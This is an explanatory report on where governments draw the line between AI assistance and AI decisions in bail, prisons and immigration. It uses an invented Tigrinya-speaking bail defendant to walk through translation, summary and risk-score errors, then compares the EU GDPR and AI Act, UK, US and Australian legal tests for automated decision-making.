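# AI assistance and AI decisions: where governments draw the line in courts, prisons and immigration control

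## How a case reaches a decision, and where AI enters

Courts, prisons and immigration authorities increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in the work that leads up to a decision about a person. Software translates what people say, condenses case files, searches the law, drafts documents and estimates who is likely to reoffend. Governments and judiciaries commonly allow AI to support the person who decides, but not to replace that person. In the European Union, *Recital 61* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", though a recital explains the law and is not one of its binding articles. The judges of England and Wales adopted almost the same rule in October 2026. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows AI "to support but not replace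 judicial decision-making". The Home Office, the British interior ministry, takes the same position on asylum. Its AI tools "do not make decisions on claims", a spokesperson told WIRED, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

The rule matters most where the decision can lock someone up, because a court can repay money it took by mistake but cannot give back three months in a cell. Bail is an especially hard case because the accused has not yet been convicted. A judge has to decide whether the accused goes home or waits in jail until the trial, based partly on a forecast of whether they will return to court and whether they will commit an offence in the meantime. People in pretrial detention make up about a third of the world's prisoners, according to *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) by Margaret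 Satterthwaite, the United Nations special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers.

### Tools that predict and tools that write

Predictive AI uses patterns in past data to produce a forecast, usually a number or a category. The main example in criminal justice is the risk assessment instrument, which turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of reoffending or missing court. Generative AI produces new content, such as a translation, a summary or a draft judgment. JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform charity, also counts simple automation that follows fixed rules as AI. This broader definition is useful here because a risk score may be just a weighted checklist that a clerk could add up on paper.

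The two kinds of tool tend to mislead in different ways. A score looks precise, and the reader may forget that it describes a group. A generated text reads smoothly, and the reader has no way of noticing what it leaves out. But the kind of output does not settle how close a tool comes to the decision. In Nigeria, Satterthwaite reports, the organisation Citizens' Gavel is working on a system that lets prosecutors scan a paper case file and receive a quick legal opinion, to help them judge whether pretrial release is possible. The output is text, yet it bears on the same question as a bail score. (The aim there is to get people out of detention sooner, in days where it now takes months.)

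### One bail case, from arrest to appeal

Yonas is an invented defendant in an invented court that uses AI at every step. Police arrest him over tools missing from the building site where he works. He speaks Tigrinya and very little of the court's language.

In his statement to the police, Yonas says that he lives with his cousin and that he slept at the site during two weeks when the shifts ran late. Software transcribes the recording and translates it as "I stay with my cousin, I have been sleeping at the site," which leaves out the two weeks. International law entitles a defendant in a criminal case to a free interpreter, but an interpreter at the hearing does not correct a statement already in the file. Satterthwaite warns that machine translation remains much less reliable for languages with few texts online, and Tigrinya is one of them. The prosecutor then reads a translation in which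 the doubtful sentence is not marked.

**The case summary.** A generative tool condenses forty pages into one. HMCTS (2026), the agency that runs the courts of England and Wales, lists case summaries among the uses it is exploring, along with transcription and search. In Yonas's summary, the sentence about the site becomes "no settled address". A summary that plays down a piece of evidence may lead the judge to disregard it, which Satterthwaite gives as one reason why assistance and interference are so hard to separate. As the standard remedy, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires judges always to read the underlying documents. Doing so would catch an error the summary introduced, but not so easily this one, because the underlying document is itself the faulty translation.

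**Legal research.** A search tool can return statutes and earlier bail rulings, but the judge does not see what it left out. The judiciary's guidance advises against using AI to find law that the judge cannot verify independently. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a set of worked examples for the AI Act, distinguishes a search by keyword or area of law from a tool that analyses the facts of the case and selects precedents to fit them. If the second kind of tool works from Yonas's summary, it will return rulings about defendants with no address.

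**The risk score.** The court's instrument gives points for past missed hearings, pending charges, age and housing. It labels everyone with 6 or more points "high risk", and the judge may see only that label. Yonas has 7 points because he has no stable address. With one, he would have 5. Suppose that of every 100 past defendants with 7 points, 30 missed a hearing and 70 did not. Even a judge who sees the score can't tell from it which group Yonas belongs to.

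A further rule turns the label into a **recommendation** to detain Yonas. The rule reflects a policy choice that a 30 per cent chance of a missed hearing justifies jailing all 100 people, including the 70 who would have returned. It adds no new fact about Yonas. Whoever set the threshold made that choice, and may well have been an official or a vendor with no part in the case. Satterthwaite recommends that predictive analytics never serve as a basis for detention, which is stricter than the common rule that a judge may take a score into account.

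**The draft order.** The Commission's examples include systems that analyse the facts and submissions, identify the applicable law and draft a ruling with its reasoning. Such a draft would state as a finding that Yonas has no stable address and is likely to abscond. The judge could detain him by signing it, but she would have to write a different ruling to release him.

**The decision.** The judge has full authority to release Yonas, and the error is easiest to correct at this stage. If she asks him through an interpreter where he lives, he can tell her. But she needs a reason to ask, and she needs time. Satterthwaite points out that a judge who checks a tool's work by repeating it loses the hours the tool was meant to save.

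**The reasons and the appeal.** Suppose the judge detains Yonas and writes that he has no fixed home. Under the English guidance, judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, but they have no general duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Some courts do disclose it. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, a study of the European rules, cites a Dutch court that acknowledged in 2024 that it had used ChatGPT for background figures in a damages claim. If Yonas's judge discloses nothing, the ruling and its ground will look ordinary to his lawyer and the appeal court. They can question the finding about his address, but they are unlikely to trace it to a translation. As Satterthwaite observes of policing tools, nobody can challenge a technology that never appears in the court's record.

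### Three ways an output becomes the outcome

The AI outputs in this case count as assistance as long as the judge uses them to inform her own decision. An AI output that fixes the outcome is a determination. Yonas's score could become a determination in three ways, without any change to the software.

It could happen by law. If the bail statute kept every defendant with 6 points or more in custody, the judge's signature would be a formality. This form is the easiest to detect, because anyone can read the statute, and the common rule forbids it most plainly. Scottish Legal News reported in *England* (2026) that the English position statement bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

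An administrative default is less visible. It is the outcome that follows from a score unless a person acts to change it. Suppose the statute leaves the decision to the judge, but the jail's procedure is to hold anyone with a "high" label until a judge has looked at the file. If Yonas arrives on Friday evening and the judge sits on Monday, the score alone keeps him in a cell for three nights. Defaults can also lead to release, as when low scorers go home without seeing a judge. To find a default, one has to look beyond the statute to procedure manuals and software settings, and ask what happens if nobody acts.

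The remaining possibility is that the judge is free to depart from the recommendation in every case but, out of habit, never does. This habit isn't written into any rule, so the evidence has to come from counting decisions. But a judge who agrees with the tool 95 times in 100 may be deferring to it, or may have reached the same view independently. The cases that help distinguish the two are those where the tool was wrong and somebody could have noticed.

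A British dispute concerns this difference between formal power and practice. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) applies rules to immigration records and recommends the next action to consider in each case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation, that there are no targets for either, and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool". The campaign group Privacy International (2025) complained to the ICO that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review. Whether the review is adequate depends on how often staff reject recommendations, how long they spend on each case and what information they can see, not just on whether they can reject them. Data protection law uses a related test, defining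 a solely automated decision as roughly one in which no person had a meaningful part.

### Following, departing and objecting

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Even a diligent judge can have it. If she has a long list of cases and sees a number based on thousands of past defendants, she has a fair reason to trust it over her own first impression, and on average the number may be better. But she then also trusts it when one of the inputs was false.

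The judge also has an incentive to follow the tool's recommendation. If she releases Yonas against it and he disappears, people will know she overrode the tool, but if she detains him when he would have come back, no one will find out. Satterthwaite relays a related concern from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, that judges may come to use their written reasons to justify *not* following the system, when reasons ought to explain the decision itself. She also cites the UN Secretary-General's concern that judges could face reprisals for deviating from a system's recommendation.

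An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. The AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system (the Act's category for permitted systems that must meet strict requirements) be able to override or reverse its output. To use that power well in practice, a reviewer also needs information that the tool did not supply, and time to use it. Yonas's judge has the power from the start, but she doesn't have the missing clause about the two weeks. A high rate of overrides is not necessarily a good sign, because a judge can depart from a sound recommendation out of prejudice or impatience.

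Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn of, question and reverse the machine's part in a decision. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires states to provide remedies, including a way to contest decisions that AI has substantially informed. People can only use such a remedy if they know that a tool was involved. Britain's asylum process falls short here, even though it lets asylum seekers correct the record of their interview. They are not allowed to see the AI summary of it that the caseworker reads, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation published in October 2026 by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, reports that nobody tells them such a summary exists.

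### Who draws the line

Legislatures set the outer limits on AI use. The AI Act covers both courts and immigration authorities, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice as three separate areas of high-risk use.

Within those limits, courts largely write their own rules. In 2026, Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal, jointly adopted guidelines that allow generative AI for supporting tasks but not for judicial reasoning, assessing evidence or deliberation (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*). The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* finds that many jurisdictions have published similar guidance. However, in a 2023 UNESCO survey cited by Satterthwaite,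 up to 44 per cent of people working in judicial systems had used AI for work, while only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines.

Leaving this to judges is meant to protect their independence. Governments are often parties to the cases judges hear, and a ministry that chose a judge's summarising tool, or set the threshold on her risk score, would influence her decisions. Satterthwaite therefore argues that judges must decide which tools, if any, courts adopt. The British government accepts the principle. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told Parliament that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025). In England and Wales, a steering group under the lead judge for AI must assess each new product before judges may use it.

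An immigration officer has no such independence. The officer works for a ministry, which chooses the tools, writes the instructions for using them and decides what to tell the people affected. Oversight comes mostly from outside the ministry, through tribunal appeals, inspectors and data protection authorities such as the ICO. Data protection authorities have much less power over judges, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars them from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. This difference in oversight does not reflect how much the person stands to lose. In the UK an immigration officer can order detention without first going to a judge, so a man like Yonas could win bail in the morning and be detained again by evening, based on a file governed by different rules.

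## Legal tests for whether a person or a machine decided

The legal rules for a decision depend on whether an official made it or only signed it. If the law classes the decision as automated, the authority may need a statute that permits it, and the person affected usually gains rights to information, to human review and to object. Most of those rights don't apply to decisions classed as human. European laws mainly concern what the human did, and American laws how much weight the machine's output carried. An Australian court considered the more basic question of whether anyone had reached a conclusion at all.

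### "Solely automated" in European law

The oldest test comes from Article 2 of the French data protection law of January 1978, which covered decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. It set a stricter rule for courts than for anyone else. Administrative bodies and companies could not base such a decision solely on a profile of the person produced by automated processing, so a prefect could consider a profile along with the rest of the file. Read literally, the article barred courts from basing a decision on such a profile even in part.

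The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted the weaker rule for everyone. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The directive left out the special rule for judges, which France has kept in its own law, and did not cover what states do in criminal law.

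Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in its place since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's characteristics or behaviour. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because it means Article 22 does not stop a parliament from letting software refuse visas, as long as the statute protects the applicants.

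Because of the word "solely", Article 22 on an ordinary reading doesn't cover a faulty translation, a misleading summary or a score that the judge weighs with other evidence, however much it contributes to the result. Read literally, the word would also exempt any process that ends with a single human click. Regulators rejected that literal reading early. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) recounts that British and EU guidance already expected reviewers to check a system's recommendation and not to apply it "routinely". The ICO added that reviewers who routinely agree with a system, and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, may be taking solely automated decisions.

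Police, prosecutors and prisons come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. It applies when an authority uses personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or to carry out a sentence. A parole score therefore falls under the directive, while an asylum refusal is an administrative decision and normally falls under the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. The directive makes no exception for consent, which makes sense because people in custody are rarely free to refuse. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

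### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 is harder to apply when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells information on people's creditworthiness. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, the company told her the score and outlined its method. It cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

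In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The CJEU began with the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define. Under a recital, a decision "may include a measure", and the judges read the term broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. That reading made the condition of sole automation easy to meet, because software alone produces the score. The later actions of the bank's staff were relevant only to whether the score had a significant effect on OQ. The judges held that it did, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision where the score plays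 "a determining role" in the grant of credit.

The judges also saw a practical problem with counting only the bank's refusal as a decision, because OQ could then not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give her one, since it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU therefore treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds the scoring company even if no one complains, unless an exception applies.

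The same reasoning could apply to a prison or an immigration office that buys risk scores from a contractor. But the ruling covers cases where the recipient "draws strongly" on the score, a phrase from the Wiesbaden court's question, and it sets no threshold. A commentary on Mondaq, *With Reference to the Judgment of the Court of Justice*, asks what the phrase means in practice. "Almost all" described one bank's habits, and nobody knows whether 80 per cent would be enough. It is also uncertain how the ruling applies to a ministry that both calculates the score and acts on it. The judges stressed that three parties were involved and that a narrow reading would let the scoring company escape the rule. That concern does not arise when a ministry runs its own tool, since it takes the final decision and holds the calculation. A detainee could still rely on the broad meaning of "decision", but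 not on the argument that a narrow reading would leave a gap in protection. The ruling also interprets the GDPR and not the Law Enforcement Directive, though the two provisions use nearly the same words.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws that would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are lawful. The three grounds would stay the same, but the draft adds that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would help banks and insurers more than public authorities, which would still need a law. On 1 July 2026 the package was still going through the legislative process, and disagreement had delayed a vote among member states, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026). The AI Omnibus, which the EU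 adopted around that time, amends the AI Act and does not change Article 22.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR in its own law as the UK GDPR, and has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision.

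Under the statute, token review now explicitly doesn't count. But Parliament also relaxed the rules for decisions found to be made by software. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations can now generally let software decide, provided they inform people, let them make representations and contest the decision, and give them access to human intervention. The old prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use special category data, which includes ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health. Without the person's explicit consent, such a decision needs a reason of substantial public interest as well as a basis in law or a contract. Asylum claims contain a lot of this data, because people flee persecution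 for their religion or politics, so software could not lawfully refuse those claims under the general permission alone.

The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published in March, gives the most detailed account of what "meaningful" human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) requires. The reviewer should have the authority to change the result and the training to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data behind the decision. The review has to happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Spot checks are not enough, because every decision has to meet these criteria and the unchecked ones have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The ICO also advises organisations to record how the human took part.

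Under the draft, a system makes no decision of its own if it merely applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as a list of payment cards that a shop accepts, but it does if it evaluates personal information to judge whether someone would be a reliable tenant. This exclusion could matter for rule-based government tools. In the Home Office's IPIC tool, a rule that only sorts files by date would probably be excluded, while a rule that combined several facts to assess the migrant's prospects would be more like the tenant assessment.

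The ICO's work on recruitment, reported in *Meaningful human involvement*, shows most clearly how it applies the test. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated ones. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. Training requires the manager to review every score, but the manager reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, so a manager using a single tool can make human decisions about some candidates and automated decisions about others.

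These criteria are not yet settled. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026 and has the same role and powers, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) explains. Regulations in force since 12 May require the regulator to produce a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In mid-November the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on the subject as "forthcoming". Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether a certain kind of process involves a human meaningfully. They could demand more than the regulator does, or declare a very brief check sufficient.

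**Law enforcement.** Police and prisons are subject to separate rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended with full effect from 5 February 2026. These rules define human involvement in the same way but cover only decisions with an adverse effect. If software releases every prisoner with a low score, those prisoners have no claim under the rules, and a prisoner just above the cut-off would have to show that the system had also decided against him. An authority can also withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, public security or the execution of a criminal penalty. The person may then not know that a machine made the decision, but the authority must reconsider it with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft guidance does not cover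 these rules.

The 2025 Act uses a much weaker test for MI5 and the other intelligence services. A decision is "entirely" automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If the process includes such an opportunity, the decision is not entirely automated, even if nobody ever uses it.

### American wordings

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Unlike Article 22, two of the three main American wordings attach duties to a tool once its output carries enough weight, rather than classifying outcomes as human or automated.

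The federal test is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency must then test the system, assess its impact, arrange human oversight and offer a way to appeal. A system can be high-impact even with human oversight, so an agency could not avoid these duties just by having an officer sign the decision. The word "principal" is the weak point, because the agency itself decides whether it applies and can describe a score as one of five factors, none of them principal. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to put the required practices in place. It binds executive agencies, including the immigration authorities, but not the federal courts or the states, whose judges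 decide most bail cases.

California's privacy regulator chose a test closer to the British one. Its rules cover technology that uses computation to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, but the regulator dropped that phrase. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until the start of 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The rules apply to businesses, not to the state's courts, prisons or police.

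Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had the widest wording. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* gives the law's start date as 30 June 2026, but the governor signed a replacement on 14 May, so this definition never took effect. The new law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by constraining or ranking the options. In a single case, it is harder to prove that an output affected the result than that it could have, which was enough under the old test.

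Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists essential government services among the areas the law covers, along with housing, employment and lending, but does not list bail, parole or detention.

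### The mental process in Australian law

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the computer's output favoured the individual, and the government argued that it was not a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, of which some 335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An authorised officer spoke to both men and then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter agreed to accept a lump sum of 839,115.43 dollars and described this "payout figure" as including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on it to borrow money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said that it had not yet decided about the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a small part.

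Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They accepted that, on a natural reading, the letter promised to settle the whole debt, but held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never considered whether to waive the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority. The letter was therefore an outward act that expressed no conclusion, so the judges found that no decision had been made.

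The judges took this formula from *Semunigus*, a 1999 refugee case. A tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to the registry on the same day that late submissions arrived. Everyone agreed that he had made up his mind, but they disputed whether his signature had made the decision final. Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*, thought the problem there was too different for the formula to be a good guide. Departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, he wrote, and the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have considered whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise an official could disown a letter by saying that it differed from what he had meant to send. Kerr compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with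 an error and signs it unread.

The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair but thought such situations were unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this, given how much officials and automated systems now depend on each other. He seems more likely to be right, since agencies now have software that can write a different letter for every case. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal, as Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* notes, so the majority's view stands.

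Under the majority's rule, a computer-generated order to detain someone might not be a decision, and so might give no authority to hold him, if nobody had considered his case. For the same reason, an agency could take back a computer-generated letter granting his release. Parliament can avoid the problem by passing a law that treats a program's decision as the agency's own. Kerr cited such a law on business names, and Australia's Migration Act contains a similar provision for decisions by the immigration minister.

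### One officer, 100 recommendations

Suppose an immigration officer reviews the files of 100 detainees in one morning. For each detainee, software recommends release or continued detention. She spends a minute on each file, approves 98 recommendations and changes two.

As with the judge who agrees with her tool 95 times in 100, the official's approvals alone do not show that she defers to the software. The minute she spends on each file is better evidence, because nobody can read forty pages in that time. Still, a minute may be enough if the only question is whether a travel document has expired. The table includes each test as if it applied to her office, although several of them would not.

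| Test | Likely result | Further facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely automated" (GDPR Article 22, Law Enforcement Directive Article 11) | Automated, if she merely confirmed what the screen showed | What she opened and considered in that minute, and whether she was free to disagree |
| SCHUFA ruling | Automated, if the recommendation came from another body and settled nearly every case | Who produced it, and how often outcomes follow it across the whole office |
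| UK "meaningful human involvement" | Automated for any file she only glanced at | Her training, her access to the evidence, and a record for each file |
| UK intelligence services | Human | Only whether she had an opportunity to reject or influence the result |
| "Principal basis" (M-25-21) | The tool is high-impact, with or without her review | What else the decisions rested on |
| "Replace or substantially replace" (California) | Automated, unless she analysed the output and other relevant information | Whether she could interpret the output, and what else she looked at |
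| "Substantial factor" (Colorado, repealed) | The tool is covered | Whether the output could have altered the outcome |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado, from 2027) | The tool is probably covered | Whether the output did affect the outcome |
| *Pintarich*, majority | Human, if she reached a conclusion on each file | Whether she considered each case or approved them as a batch |
| *Pintarich*, dissent | A valid or at least apparent decision in every case | Whether she had authority and followed the agency's normal practice |

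The two changes show that she had the power to disagree and sometimes used it, which would count in her favour under the European and Californian tests. But under the British regulator's approach, they are little evidence of how she handled the other 98 people's cases. She may have read those two files because something on the first page looked odd, and glanced at the rest.

The SCHUFA ruling raises a different difficulty, because a court applying it would need to know when she saw each recommendation as well as how often she agreed with it. Suppose she had spent an hour on every file, formed her own view before looking at the screen, and still agreed 98 times. Her decisions would match the recommendations just as closely, but she would not have drawn on them at all.

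A detainee would struggle to prove any of this, because the office holds the logs that show which documents the official viewed and how long she had each file open. The GDPR and the UK rules entitle people to specific information about a decision only if it qualifies as automated. If the office classes its decisions as human, the detainee may need the logs to prove otherwise, but he has no right to demand them under those provisions until he has proved it.

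## How the EU AI Act sorts tasks in courts, policing and migration

The AI Act classifies a tool before any official has used it, whereas under data protection law the outcome depends on what an official did with a machine's output. The Act's classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system and supplies it under their own name. A system is normally high-risk if its intended purpose matches an entry in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

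Under the AI Act, human involvement in a decision "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Suppose one judge reads the whole file before she looks at the tool's draft order, and another signs whatever the tool produces. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the first judge has made a human decision and the second perhaps has not. Under the AI Act, both use the same high-risk system, and in either case its provider must manage risks, check the data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible.

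The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to help providers classify their own systems. They are not binding, because only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide. The Commission had apparently not published one by early December.

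### Research, drafting and clerical work in courts

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers tools that help a judicial authority with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and "applying the law to a concrete set of facts". The annex joins these two tasks with "and", but the Commission reads them as alternatives, so a tool that helps with either is high-risk.

The Act regulates much AI legal research as high-risk, even though it only assists the judge, who still decides. A tool that analyses the facts of Yonas's case and picks the bail rulings that fit them is high-risk even if it never recommends an outcome. A tool that infers a line of legal reasoning from several sources is most likely high-risk too. The Commission explains that both kinds of help matter a great deal to the individual decision. If Yonas's judge sees only rulings about defendants with no address, she is more likely to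 detain him, even though nobody has told her what to decide.

A search by keyword or area of law is not high-risk, and the European Commission reads this exemption broadly. It would exempt a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the rulings it finds. But if a judge typed "bail for a defendant who sleeps at his workplace", the database would select precedents to fit the facts, much as the high-risk tool does, so the difference lies mainly in how the provider describes the product.

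Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments and communication between staff, from the high-risk rules. The Commission adds assigning cases to judges by workload, checking that someone has paid the court fee, and answering questions on a court's website. It also excludes software that transcribes hearings, although it concedes that the transcript may become evidence and that errors in it can affect fundamental rights. The software's purpose is to record what people say, and a mistake does not change that. By the same reasoning, the rules would probably not cover the software that dropped two weeks from Yonas's police statement, although every later error in his case began with that omission.

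Tools for the parties' lawyers also fall outside point 8(a), because the parties do not act on the court's behalf. The same research software can therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it and not when a defence lawyer does. An expert, such as a psychologist, who writes a report on the court's instructions may count as acting for the court, while one hired by a party does not. Prosecutors generally come under the entries for law enforcement, though a sufficiently independent prosecutor may also count as a judicial authority. Leaving out defence lawyers makes sense because they are supposed to argue one side. But the exclusion would also cover lawyers for a ministry that is defending an asylum refusal in court, and the judge will read their AI-written account of the case.

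General chatbots are harder to classify because their providers offer them for almost any use. If a provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats the chatbot as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them. If the provider does exclude them and a court still adopts the chatbot to weigh evidence, the court may take on the provider's duties because it has changed the system's purpose.

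### Scores and checks in policing and migration

Point 6 lists five uses by or for law enforcement authorities: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending or reoffending, and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, another set of worked examples, classes reoffending scores as high-risk at every stage, from the police station and the criminal court to prison and parole. In the example about young suspects in police detention, the tool is high-risk even though officials weigh the score alongside other information and make the final decision themselves.

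Under the Act, a criminal court counts as both a judicial and a law enforcement authority, so a bail tool can fall under two points of the annex. Yonas's score estimates the risk of a missed hearing, not a crime, so it would more likely count as profiling during a prosecution.

Yonas's score might not fall under the Act, because the Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. If officials chose the points by hand and the computer only adds them up, the instrument is probably not an AI system, although it would have the same effect on him. The Commission treats a rule-based program this way in one of its border examples, but only while the program runs on its own. If an AI system supplies it with overstay rates and the program uses them to flag individual travellers, the combination is high-risk.

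Point 7 covers AI used to detect lies, assess the risk that a traveller or migrant poses, help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and detect or identify people. Help with an application can come long before the decision. A tool that analyses recorded speech to suggest where an asylum seeker comes from is high-risk, because the examiner may rely on the result when deciding what to believe. The EU's asylum agency is developing a tool to help identify nationality from speech, according to *Cop out*, a report by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe.

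In all three areas, a small change in the task can change its classification. The pairs in the table follow the European Commission's examples for courts and policing and those in its *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

| Not high-risk | High-risk, or possibly so |
|---|---|
| Assigning cases to judges by workload | Assessing whether a case needs one judge or a panel |
| Finding where a topic came up in a hearing transcript | Summarising the transcript or selecting its key arguments |
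| Checking that a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk form | Predicting whether the offender will reoffend |
| Marking word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements | Labelling those differences as doubts about credibility |
| Verifying a travel document at a border check | Detecting a forged document as a step in examining an asylum claim |
| Flagging a vehicle for inspection after an unusually long journey | Flagging a traveller in it as a migration risk |

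The two vehicle tools could use the same number-plate data. In the Commission's view, the first stays outside the high-risk rules even if border guards routinely then check the passengers. A passenger could therefore face the same roadside questions under either tool, but only the second would be subject to the high-risk rules.

### Four exceptions, and the rule on profiling

A system on the list can still avoid high-risk status if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The Act assumes that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly.

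One exception covers narrow procedural tasks. Under it, a court may use AI to sort incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance. The system loses the exception if it also recommends whether the court should admit a claim, based on more than purely technical checks, even if court staff review the recommendation.

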